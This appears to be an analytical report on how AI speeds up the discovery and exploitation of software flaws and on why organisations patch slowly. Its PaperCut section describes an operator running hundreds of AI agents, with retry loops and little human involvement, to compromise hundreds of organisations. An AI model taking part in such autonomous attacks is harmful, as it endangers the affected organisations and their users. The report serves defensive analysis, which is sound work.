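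AI tools are also unreliable at writing exploits. Google found that some AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often left traces security teams could recognise. Hundreds of supposed exploits for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared within days of the patches in October, and most did not work. The number of published exploits may therefore rise much faster than the number of successful attacks.

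Google's count of zero-days provides indirect evidence. It found 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google's analysts had previously seen the annual numbers stabilising, so August may mark a break. The count does not show how attackers found the flaws, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. There is also at least one direct example. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google may have stopped the attack by finding the exploit first.

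### The PaperCut campaign

Some people doubted earlier reports of AI-run attacks. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to get into about 30 targets, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers the sceptical reaction. The evidence in the PaperCut case is stronger, because two security firms investigated it separately and one of them recovered the operator's working files.

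PaperCut released emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, according to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, a new operator, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to develop exploits for the same flaws. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attacks, had been watching the operator's internet address since early July.

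The operator started with an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim just under four hours later. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the agents had full administrative control of a victim's network two hours after that. In the fastest case, they went from break-in to full control in five minutes. At one point the campaign compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted at least 440 compromised servers and 395 named organisations across 48 countries, with 204 of those organisations in education.

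However, the operator gained full control at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or 3%. GreyNoise saw gaps of several days in which the operator did not follow up a break-in, so some of the other 383 may have escaped because nobody got round to them rather than because they had good defences.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* shows that the work was uneven. The first full run, on 1 September, had 517 targets. A file from the same day sorts 291 failed targets by cause, so that the next attempt could address each problem. The software could work on 200 targets at a time and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. A human team could keep such records too, but sorting out hundreds of small failures would be long, tedious work.

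The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and used tools through OpenAI's Codex software. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a developer cannot recall or correct the copies. The campaign evidently did not require the strongest closed models. In AISI's internal cyber evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in 2025, and later AISI tests found a narrower gap. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the frontier's more recent jumps.

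DeepSeek's technology was also used in a campaign that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traced to a Chinese-speaking attacker. In that campaign, AI searched for targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from manual work. People seem to have been much less involved in the PaperCut campaign. GreyNoise told SC Media that AI did the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously and that a person appeared to interrupt a handful of times.

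### Why a laboratory time is a lower bound

A laboratory clock usually covers only part of an attack. In the field, an attacker must also decide to start, find targets, deal with failures and work around defenders:

**time to a real attack ≥ time to develop the exploit**

Some of the other work can overlap with development, as when the PaperCut operator compiled target lists while the agents were still building the exploit. But a real attack takes at least as long as its development stage. AISI's ranges have also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms, each of which could slow or stop an attack. Quoting the fastest of 12 runs lowers the figure further.

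| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues, average success | CVE entry | Checked exploit on a private copy | About 18 minutes |
| Thesis9, on AISI's Zero Energy | Start of the run | Simulated network taken over | 5 hours 18 minutes (fastest) |
| SC Media, on PaperCut | Empty workspace | First real break-in | Under 4 hours |
| SC Media, on PaperCut | Patch release | First break-in by this operator | About 4 days |

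The last two rows describe the same break-in, which came roughly 100 hours after the patch. The AI-assisted work took less than four of those hours, so even an instant exploit would have cut the time to this operator's first attack by only 4%. Most of the delay came before the operator began. A system that constantly watches for patches could remove nearly all of the wait, which makes exploit_agent important even if many of its exploits fail.

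The bound applies only to the same model and a comparable target. A better model can be faster than an older one was in the laboratory, and a weak real network can be taken over faster than a strong simulated one. The five-minute takeover in the PaperCut campaign is consistent with the five hours on Zero Energy, because AISI had hardened its network and the victim's was probably much easier to attack. Ullah and colleagues' 18 minutes also include rebuilding the vulnerable software, which an attacker can sometimes skip.

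### New attackers or old weaknesses?

The PaperCut campaign suggests that AI saves attackers labour. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI's strongest effect was to reduce the human effort needed, and that the techniques were familiar. The campaign is weak evidence for Google's warning that AI makes attacks more accessible to criminals with limited technical skill, since the operator's address had already featured in attacks on products from five other suppliers. Others had exploited the PaperCut flaws first, but AI let this operator catch up within hours and attack hundreds of organisations at once.

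John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, puts more weight on old weaknesses. He told Matthews that attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The 12 full takeovers in the PaperCut campaign fit that description. The agents used stolen credentials in some and Windows flaws from 2021 in others, and they needed neither in the rest because the PaperCut server already had excessive privileges. Installing the PaperCut patch promptly would have kept this operator out, but the agents found several routes to full control, which suggests that an attacker who got in another way could have done similar damage.

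Many attackers log in with valid credentials, as in Rapid7's incidents, and software patches don't stop them. AI can speed up the theft of credentials too. CyberInsider reports a case from Google's third-quarter findings in which one criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

The low price of exploits is further evidence that writing them was not the main obstacle to attacks. From September 2025, anyone could download CVE-Genie, which had produced exploits for half of a large sample of flaws at about $5 each. Yet VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose only modestly in the first half of 2026. Attackers still needed targets worth attacking and a way to profit from them. VulnCheck's count ends before the PaperCut campaign and August's jump in zero-days, so it may understate the effect of cheap exploits.

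The two views are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. AI has mostly made familiar attacks easier to carry out in bulk. A bank that skilled criminals already attacked within days of a patch may notice only a modest change. The change is larger for a school that patches slowly, the kind of organisation that Murphy and Stone expected AI to put at risk. More than half of the PaperCut victims were in education, although GreyNoise thinks this is because of who buys the software, not because the operator chose to target the sector.

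## How long do organisations take to install fixes?

An organisation that installed the PaperCut patch within four days would have kept out the operator of the AI-run campaign. Most organisations take longer than that, even when criminals are already using the flaw. The largest public set of measurements is in the 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon, which draws on more than a billion records of flaws found and fixed. According to CISO Platform's summary of the report, the median time to fully fix a flaw on CISA's KEV list rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, and the median organisation had 16 to deal with, up from 11.

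The report's data cover 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). They end before the surge in AI-found flaws, so patching had already slowed when that surge began. During the surge, Microsoft's fixes for 2026 passed 5,100 by early November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The 43-day median also makes organisations look faster than they are, because it must cover only the flaws they finished fixing. If it covered every flaw, at least half would have been fixed by day 43, but organisations fully fixed only 26%. This median can even rise when performance improves, because fixing a flaw that had been open for 200 days adds a slow case to the data. That is unlikely to explain the change in 2025, since the share of flaws fully fixed fell at the same time.

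### How a survival curve works

Survival analysis, a method familiar from medical research, keeps the unfinished cases in view. Medical researchers use it to follow how many patients are still alive at each point after a diagnosis. Here the "survivors" are flaws that remain open. The analyst picks a common starting event and calculates, for each day t after it:

**S(t) = instances still open on day t / all instances**

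An instance is one flaw on one machine, so a single flaw on 500 machines counts 500 times.

Suppose a company has ten machines with the same flaw. It fixes nine of them, on days 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 20, 35, 50 and 80, and never fixes the tenth. On day 28, the median time for the completed fixes is 7.5 days, which sounds quick, but 40% of the machines are still open. The survival curve gives this share as S(28) = 4/10. Later fixes will change the median but not S(28).

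The full method also handles instances that the analyst could follow for only part of the time. If CISA listed a flaw ten days before the data ended, the method counts the flaw's instances for those ten days and then drops them from the calculation. A simple year-end count would treat them as failures, although their owners had barely had time to act.

Qualys, a security firm that scans its customers' machines for flaws, supplied the records behind Verizon's curve, which starts on the day CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 35% of instances were still open on day 28 in the 2025 data, compared with 27% a year earlier. The curve then levels off with about 9% of instances, or roughly 47 million, still open, and organisations seem unlikely to fix these soon.

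The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days. The load grew much faster than before, from 295.8 million instances to 527.3 million, a rise of 78%. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows how much work organisations got through:

**2024: 73% × 295.8 million ≈ 216 million closed by day 28**

**2025: 65% × 527.3 million ≈ 343 million closed by day 28**

Organisations thus closed about 59% more instances within four weeks and still fell further behind.

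The growth in instances probably overstates the growth in work. A single update can fix several flaws on the same machine, closing several instances at once. Some of the rise may also come from Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon's count of KEVs per organisation grew by 45%, from 11 to 16, which is large but well short of 78%.

### Why the medians are 9, 43 and 87 days

The credit-rating agency Moody's published a much longer estimate in October 2026, with a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). All three medians can be correct, as a made-up case shows. A supplier discloses a flaw on day 0, and a company's scanner detects it on day 44, perhaps because attacks began late and nobody looked for it earlier. The company has fixed half of its affected machines by day 53 and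 the last one by day 87.

| Measurement | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to fix, typical machine | 53 − 44 | 9 |
| Detection to fix, last machine | 87 − 44 | 43 |
| Disclosure to fix, last machine | 87 − 0 | 87 |

The numbers in this case were chosen to match the published medians, so the case shows only that those medians are compatible. The gap between the published 43 and 87 days has other causes too. Moody's used data from February 2026, collected by the security-ratings firm Bitsight, on flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Qualys's customers pay to have their machines scanned and are probably quicker than average. Moody's median also appears to include flaws that nobody has fixed, which Verizon's cannot, because Poireault describes the 87 days as the point at which half of the flaws remain open.

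The 9-day figure is the most useful of the three for a manager who wants to know whether staff respond promptly. The time to fix the last machine is a better guide to the risk of a break-in. Moody's figure comes closest to measuring how long attackers have, since they can start work as soon as a flaw is public. Moody's data also suggest that evidence of real attacks shortens patching time only modestly, by 19%, from 107 days to 87.

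More recently, Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (November 2026) reported Microsoft's finding that fewer than half of sampled enterprise devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. This delay is measured from the update's release, so it doesn't include time spent waiting for Microsoft to produce the fix. Microsoft releases its main security updates monthly, so a device that always takes more than two weeks to install them lacks the latest fixes about half the time or more.

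### What the time goes on

Installing a patch on one machine may take minutes. Most of the delay comes from the surrounding work, some of which is done for good reasons.

Installing a fix at once and delaying it for testing both carry risks. On 13 January 2026 Microsoft released a Windows update that made some applications freeze or fail when they saved files to cloud storage. Microsoft listed the problem on its public status page a week later and resolved it with another update on 23 January. A company that installed the first update at once could have had failing applications for ten days, while one that waited until the 23rd avoided the problem but spent those ten days exposed to every flaw that the first update fixed.

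Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the flaw. Attackers never use the great majority of flaws, so a week of testing usually doesn't make an organisation less secure. But when they do use one, the attack may come within days of the patch. An organisation that tests every update for the same length of time will be too cautious about most of them and too slow to install the few that fix flaws attackers use.

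Microsoft tries to shorten the testing by releasing optional previews. *Microsoft evolving Windows 11 vulnerability management*, a copy of a company statement from July 2026, says these come out two weeks before the monthly security update so that organisations can look for compatibility problems. But the previews contain new features and general improvements, not the security fixes, so organisations can't use them to check whether a security fix will break something.

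Change windows add more waiting. Many organisations allow alterations to important systems only at set times, such as one night a month, so that staff are ready if something goes wrong. Suppose that a company tests each patch for 7 days, holds a weekly approval meeting and has a monthly change window. A patch waits half of each interval on average:

**7 + 3.5 + 15 = 25.5 days**

This company spends 18.5 of the days waiting for a scheduled date. Nobody has worked slowly, and hiring more testers would not help much. Moving to a weekly change window would cut the average to 7 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 14 days.

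A monthly window for installing patches works well when the supplier also releases them monthly. It works less well for urgent fixes released outside that schedule, and Microsoft (2026) told customers in May to prepare for more of these.

Large organisations also lose time finding out who should act. A server may run a program that one department bought, another department uses and an outside contractor maintains. Each can reasonably assume that one of the others will patch it. If the server is missing from the organisation's inventory, nobody will detect the flaw. The problem grows with the number of things to look after. Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (2026) lists more applications, more types of device and now AI agents among the responsibilities of IT teams.

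Owners of unsupported equipment have no patch to install. The supplier may have gone out of business or stopped maintaining an old model. The owner can only replace the machine, isolate it from the network or accept the risk. Replacement can take years if the computer is built into an expensive machine that otherwise works well. Such equipment probably makes up part of Qualys's 9% tail.

Other systems have patches available but cannot be interrupted to install them. Many updates need a restart, and a hospital cannot restart a monitor while a patient depends on it. If a factory shuts down for maintenance every six months, a patch that needs a shutdown waits three months on average. Shutting down earlier could cost more than the attack it might prevent, particularly if the factory can restrict access to the affected system in the meantime.

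The published medians do not break down the delay by these causes. This is a serious gap because the remedies differ so much. A company's managers can decide to move a change window, but replacing a hundred old machines takes money and time.

### Is there a "speed of light" for patching?

According to Abbasi, Verizon suggests that the survival data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a theoretical limit on any process that depends on people to sort the flaws, approve the changes and wait for a change window. If such a limit exists, organisations could get past it only with a different kind of process, not with more staff or better tools.

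The best support for the idea comes from multiplying two of Verizon's figures, the median organisation's number of KEVs and the share of such flaws that organisations fully fixed. The result is 4.2 both in the 2026 report (26% of 16) and a year earlier (38% of 11). The calculation is rough, because it applies an overall share to the median organisation, but it suggests that organisations fully fixed about as many flaws as before even though they had more to fix. The steady 9-day median also fits a process that has settled at its natural pace.

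The survival curve itself fits less well. Abbasi says the limit has not moved over four reporting cycles and more than a billion records, but the same article describes organisations getting faster from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024. As a rough check, the backlog still open on day 28 was 31 million of 68.7 million instances in the first cycle and 184 million of 527.3 million in the last. The share still open was about 45% in the first cycle, 27% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. A fixed limit would not allow that much movement, and the share was still lower in 2025 than in the first year.

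Organisations also closed many more instances in 2025 than in 2024. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), describes repair productivity as stagnant, which is true of flaws fully fixed but not of instances closed. The two measures would diverge if organisations got better at patching ordinary machines but still struggled to patch the last few. In that case, human approval would be a smaller obstacle than the old, unowned or continuously running systems, and faster approval would do little to get those systems patched.

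Some organisations do much better than the average. In 2025 they patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws, 30% more than the year before. They had the same public information as everyone else but identified the likely targets early. Their share of the total still fell, from 16.6% to 12.1%, because the total grew faster. Even so, they show that a human-run process can patch faster than is typical, at least for selected flaws.

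Weak incentives may also explain the typical pace. If slow patching has had few consequences, as Murphy and Stone argue, many organisations have had little reason to find out how fast they could go. Past patching times do not show whether they were unable to go faster or did not try. Qualys concludes that organisations need automated repair "at machine speed", which it sells. Automation could remove much of the waiting for approvals and may well be right for ordinary office computers, but it could not write a missing patch or make it safe to restart a running factory.

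The name "speed of light" is therefore too strong, because the data are better evidence of how organisations perform under their present rules, and several of those rules could be changed.

### The US government's new deadlines

The US government is about to test how much a change of rules can achieve. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly they must fix flaws. It updates two earlier directives, including the one that created the KEV list in 2021. CISA gives attackers' use of AI as a reason for the directive, since it may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

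The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out the deadline for each combination. "Check" in the table means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker has got in.

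| System and flaw | Not on the KEV list | On the KEV list |
|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable, partial control | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable, total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
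| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 3 days |
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days | 3 days and check |

The deadline for fixing a flaw is at most 14 days when there is evidence of real attacks. One combination of conditions sets a three-day deadline even without that evidence, which matters because CISA often lists a flaw after attacks have begun.

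Deferring less dangerous flaws is as important to the scheme as the short deadlines. An agency can leave the least dangerous ones until the system's next scheduled upgrade or rebuild, which frees its staff to fix the urgent ones. The risk is that a deferred flaw can become urgent, since attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw more than a year after its disclosure. If CISA then adds the flaw to its list, the agency has only 3 or 14 days to fix it.

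An agency can also sometimes gain time by disconnecting a system from the internet, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. If the flaw is automatable, gives an attacker total control and is not on the KEV list, disconnecting the system extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. An agency that cannot patch within 3 days may still be able to disconnect the system.

### Can agencies meet them?

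The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" on the day they came out. Its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that a three-day deadline assumes a patch or other remedy already exists. The guidance does not cover flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw. Agencies with severe difficulty installing a particular patch are to contact CISA.

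The private-sector data support some of these doubts. Every flaw on the KEV list now has a deadline of 14 days or less, but Qualys's customers had left 35% of instances unfixed after 28 days. Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix is three times the longer deadline and 14 times the shorter one. Federal agencies may be faster or slower than these organisations, but they have the same kinds of old equipment and complicated ownership.

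The number of emergencies may be more manageable than the deadlines suggest. The median organisation in Verizon's data faces 16 KEVs a year, or about one every 23 days. A large agency will face more, though not all will fall into the three-day group. Many agencies will probably find it harder to reach every affected machine in time than to handle the number of flaws.

Agencies also have to search for intruders within the three days. In the schedule that Inside Privacy summarises, an agency decides within 2 hours of the KEV listing whether the urgent procedure applies. Between hours 2 and 24 it collects evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, and then applies the patch. It analyses the evidence on the second day and reports by hour 72. Collecting evidence first slows the fix slightly, but patching first could destroy the traces of a break-in. Agencies on this schedule can't wait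 for a weekly approval meeting, so they need to settle in advance who can authorise an emergency change.

Even choosing the right deadline can take time. The directive says that CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions for every CVE. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that CISA has rated only 45.8% of CVEs, which would leave agencies to judge more than half themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells a service that fills this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out. The gap matters least for flaws on the KEV list, which have short deadlines regardless of the other answers.

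Enforcement is also uncertain. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. The new directive requires them to assign clear responsibilities, track their fixes and identify every system that outsiders can reach. These duties could shorten delays even at agencies that miss the three-day target, since they help agencies find systems they did not know they owned.

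The new timelines take effect on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, requires matching rules by the same date. As of 5 December there were no public figures on how many agencies were ready. CISA had already begun setting very short deadlines in individual cases. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that in late October CISA told agencies to patch the exploited PHP flaws within days. The number of agencies that met that deadline is not public, and *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the extent of successful attacks as unclear.

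## What happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them?

CISA's deadlines limit how long each fix may take, but even a team that works quickly can miss a deadline if flaws arrive faster than it can fix them. Only actionable findings, meaning real flaws that somebody has to fix, count as arrivals. The backlog stays under control only if the average number of arrivals per week is below the team's capacity, which is the number of flaws it can fix in a week.

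Suppose that a software company receives 50 actionable findings a week and can fix 80. An AI scanner then doubles discovery to 100 a week, and the backlog grows by 20 a week:

**backlog after 26 weeks = 26 × (100 − 80) = 520**

**wait for a new finding = 520 / 80 = 6.5 weeks**

The company now fixes 80 flaws a week, up from 50. The 6.5-week wait assumes that the team takes findings in order of arrival. If 10 a week are dangerous and the team always fixes those first, they hardly wait at all, and the wait for the others rises to about 7.4 weeks (520 / 70). Fixing the dangerous flaws first is better, provided the team can tell which ones they are.

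Delays also start to build before arrivals reach capacity, because findings come in bursts. In the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and repair times vary at random, the average time from arrival to repair is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If a team can repair 80 flaws a week, that average is a thirtieth of a week when 50 arrive each week and a full week when 79 do.

### Faghani's model of overload

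Faghani builds a larger model on the same queue. Its critical acceleration factor is the amount by which AI can multiply discovery before the backlog starts to grow. For the invented company it is:

**critical factor = capacity / present arrivals = 80 / 50 = 1.6**

A doubling exceeds this factor. A company that already received 75 findings a week would have a factor of only 1.07, so even a slight improvement in its scanners could overload it.

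The overload may not last, because each discovery shrinks the pool of undiscovered flaws, which only new code and other changes refill. Suppose the company's software contains 5,000 undiscovered flaws, its developers add 50 a week, and it finds 1% of the pool each week. AI raises this to 2%. Findings jump to 100 a week, then decline as the pool shrinks, and fall below 80 after about 26 weeks. The backlog peaks at about 234 instead of 520 and disappears after about 56 weeks. In the long run, findings return to 50 a week, the rate at which developers create flaws. The backlog would last longer if each new AI model found kinds of flaws that earlier ones had missed, or if AI helped developers write flawed code faster.

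In the model, overload also makes people worse at choosing what to fix first. Faghani divides arrivals by the number of findings the staff can sort, and calls the result the triage load. While the load is above 1, the quality of sorting falls:

**triage quality = 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1))**

Here γ sets how sharply quality falls when staff are overloaded. If γ is 1 and a team that can sort 50 findings receives 100, quality falls to 0.5, which doubles the model's measure of exposure. The formula probably understates the problem, because it counts only actionable findings towards the load, and staff also spend time rejecting reports that turn out to be wrong.

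A backlog also helps an intruder spread. Faghani treats an organisation as a network of systems, in which the chance of a break-in spreading from one system to another depends on the strength of the link between them and on the second system's backlog. With Faghani's usual setting, one unfixed flaw gives a system 42% of its maximum susceptibility, and five give it 94%. As with an epidemic, a break-in dies out if the organisation contains affected systems faster than the intruder reaches new ones. A growing backlog can push the network past the threshold at which break-ins keep spreading, even if its connections stay the same.

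Faghani ran the model on 260 simulated systems for 70 time steps, with discovery up to ten times as fast as normal. Backlogs and risk rose as discovery sped up. Faghani then tested remedies at eight times the normal discovery rate, in a network where a few hubs have most of the connections. One doubled repair capacity. Another, segmentation, weakened every link by 60%. Segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder cannot easily move through it. Lower numbers are better in every column.

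| Remedy | Backlog per system | Risk score | Spread of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 |

Doubling repair capacity gave a much lower risk score than segmentation, and adding segmentation to the doubled capacity improved the score only slightly. Segmentation alone barely reduced the spread of compromise, which was 0.838 with no remedy. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which emphasises that segmentation can limit the spread better than faster repair alone in networks with hubs.

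This result doesn't show that segmentation is a poor investment for a real company. The simulated attacks are extreme. Under every remedy, they compromised systems carrying a fifth of the total importance within about two and a half of the 70 steps. Segmentation might help more against a slower attack. The published formula also never lets a compromised system recover, although the epidemic threshold assumes recovery. Faghani did not fit the parameters to real organisations and describes the results as a qualitative check on how the model behaves. The simulation is therefore useful for seeing how the parts interact, but not for deciding how to divide a budget between repair and segmentation.

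### Microsoft's record months

Microsoft has greatly increased the number of flaws it fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) lists 120 fixes for May, 200 for June, 570 for July, 400 for August and 974 for September. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security. From July to October it averaged about 836 fixes a month, up from around 100 a year earlier.

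The totals depend on what one includes. For July, Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counts 621 flaws instead of 570 and says that "how to count this mess is anyone's guess". Some of the 621 were in online services, where customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft said in May that AI was finding more flaws, mostly of familiar kinds, in code its engineers had already studied closely. One would expect this if AI is working through a large pool of old flaws. In that case, monthly totals should eventually fall, but November's drop is not enough evidence that the decline has begun. The totals count only finished fixes, so one cannot tell from them whether Microsoft's own backlog is growing or shrinking.

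Each fix Microsoft releases adds to its customers' queues, but their work has grown much less than eightfold because a single Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes. Attacks have not increased as fast as the number of known flaws either. Based on Microsoft's update data, KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws by 30 November, 4.7 times the figure for 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. That number may rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the autumn's flaws.

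### The Project Glasswing ledger

Microsoft pays engineers to fix its products, but open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, often depends on volunteers. Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. As part of it, Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports flaws to their maintainers.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with totals and a ledger that has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A post on the Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026) quotes the dashboard's figures for 22 May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for early September.

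| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The first column counts candidates, not confirmed flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it.

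The other two columns show that fixes have not kept up with reports. Maintainers released 20 to 27 fixes a week both before and after early September, while Anthropic's reports rose from about 50 a week to around 300. The number of reports without a patch therefore grew from about 1,500 in May to 4,458 in November. At their current pace, maintainers would need more than three years to get through them. That estimate is too high because many of the reports will turn out to be wrong and need no patch, but a maintainer still has to read them.

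VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is even more pessimistic. It counts only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, which totaled 217 by 2 November, including only 15 since early September. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, because it also includes patches that the ledger does not yet mark. *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison of the two counts by the German site KIberblick, attributes much of VulnCheck's bleak conclusion to its choice of the smaller one. It also notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

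Anthropic labels a finding a "duplicate" in its ledger when it matches another of its own findings, so the more than 1,600 duplicates VulnCheck cites don't show that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity's September review is better evidence for VulnCheck's concern, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained the low number of patches by saying that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, that maintainers patched some flaws without announcing it, and that Anthropic's reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because by November the first 1,596 reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports,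 maintainers would have patched only 39% of them.

The same article says that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Like Verizon's median, this average can only include flaws already patched, which at the time were 75 out of 530.

Candidate flaws also wait for review at Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The company responded with OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that sign up. This shortens the wait at Anthropic but moves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

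Maintainers may have to check many reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. So only six of the 25 it had assessed (24%) were vulnerabilities.

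Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. This need not conflict with curl's experience, because the figure covers findings that outside security firms had checked, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. A maintainer who gets unchecked reports should expect results closer to curl's. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October, because it was receiving so many.

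Severity ratings make sorting harder too. Garrity found that Claude put 91.5% of findings in the top two categories, whereas maintainers put only 51.3% of the same findings there. If nearly everything is rated urgent, the ratings are little help in deciding what to fix first.

### Can AI do the repairs as well?

AI has made it much cheaper to find a possible flaw, but that is only a small part of the cost of fixing one. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, count the costs of searching, checking, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it, and divide the total by the number of real flaws. For an invented example, suppose that AI produces 100 candidates for $5 each, that an expert spends an hour on each at $100 an hour, and that 25 are real and need eight hours of further work:

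**cost per fix = (100 × $5 + 100 × $100 + 25 × 8 × $100) / 25 = $1,220**

The search accounts for only $20 of the total cost, so making it free would save less than 2%. AI would have to help with checking and repair to make a large difference.

AI can already write many patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help, searching real open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The competition showed that AI can do the technical work, but the entrants did not have to persuade busy maintainers to accept their patches.

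Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an AI agent that writes and tests patches. When the company announced it in October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, or about three a week. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it.

Writing a patch is only one stage of repair. Somebody who knows the program must review it, and somebody must put it into a release. The slowest stage limits the whole process:

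**fixes released per week = the smallest of (patches written, patches reviewed, patches released)**

If a project can write 80 patches a week, review 90 and release 100, it ships 80. If AI lets it write 400, it still ships only 90, and the review backlog grows by 310 patches a week. Users then have to install the fixes, and they have backlogs of their own. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

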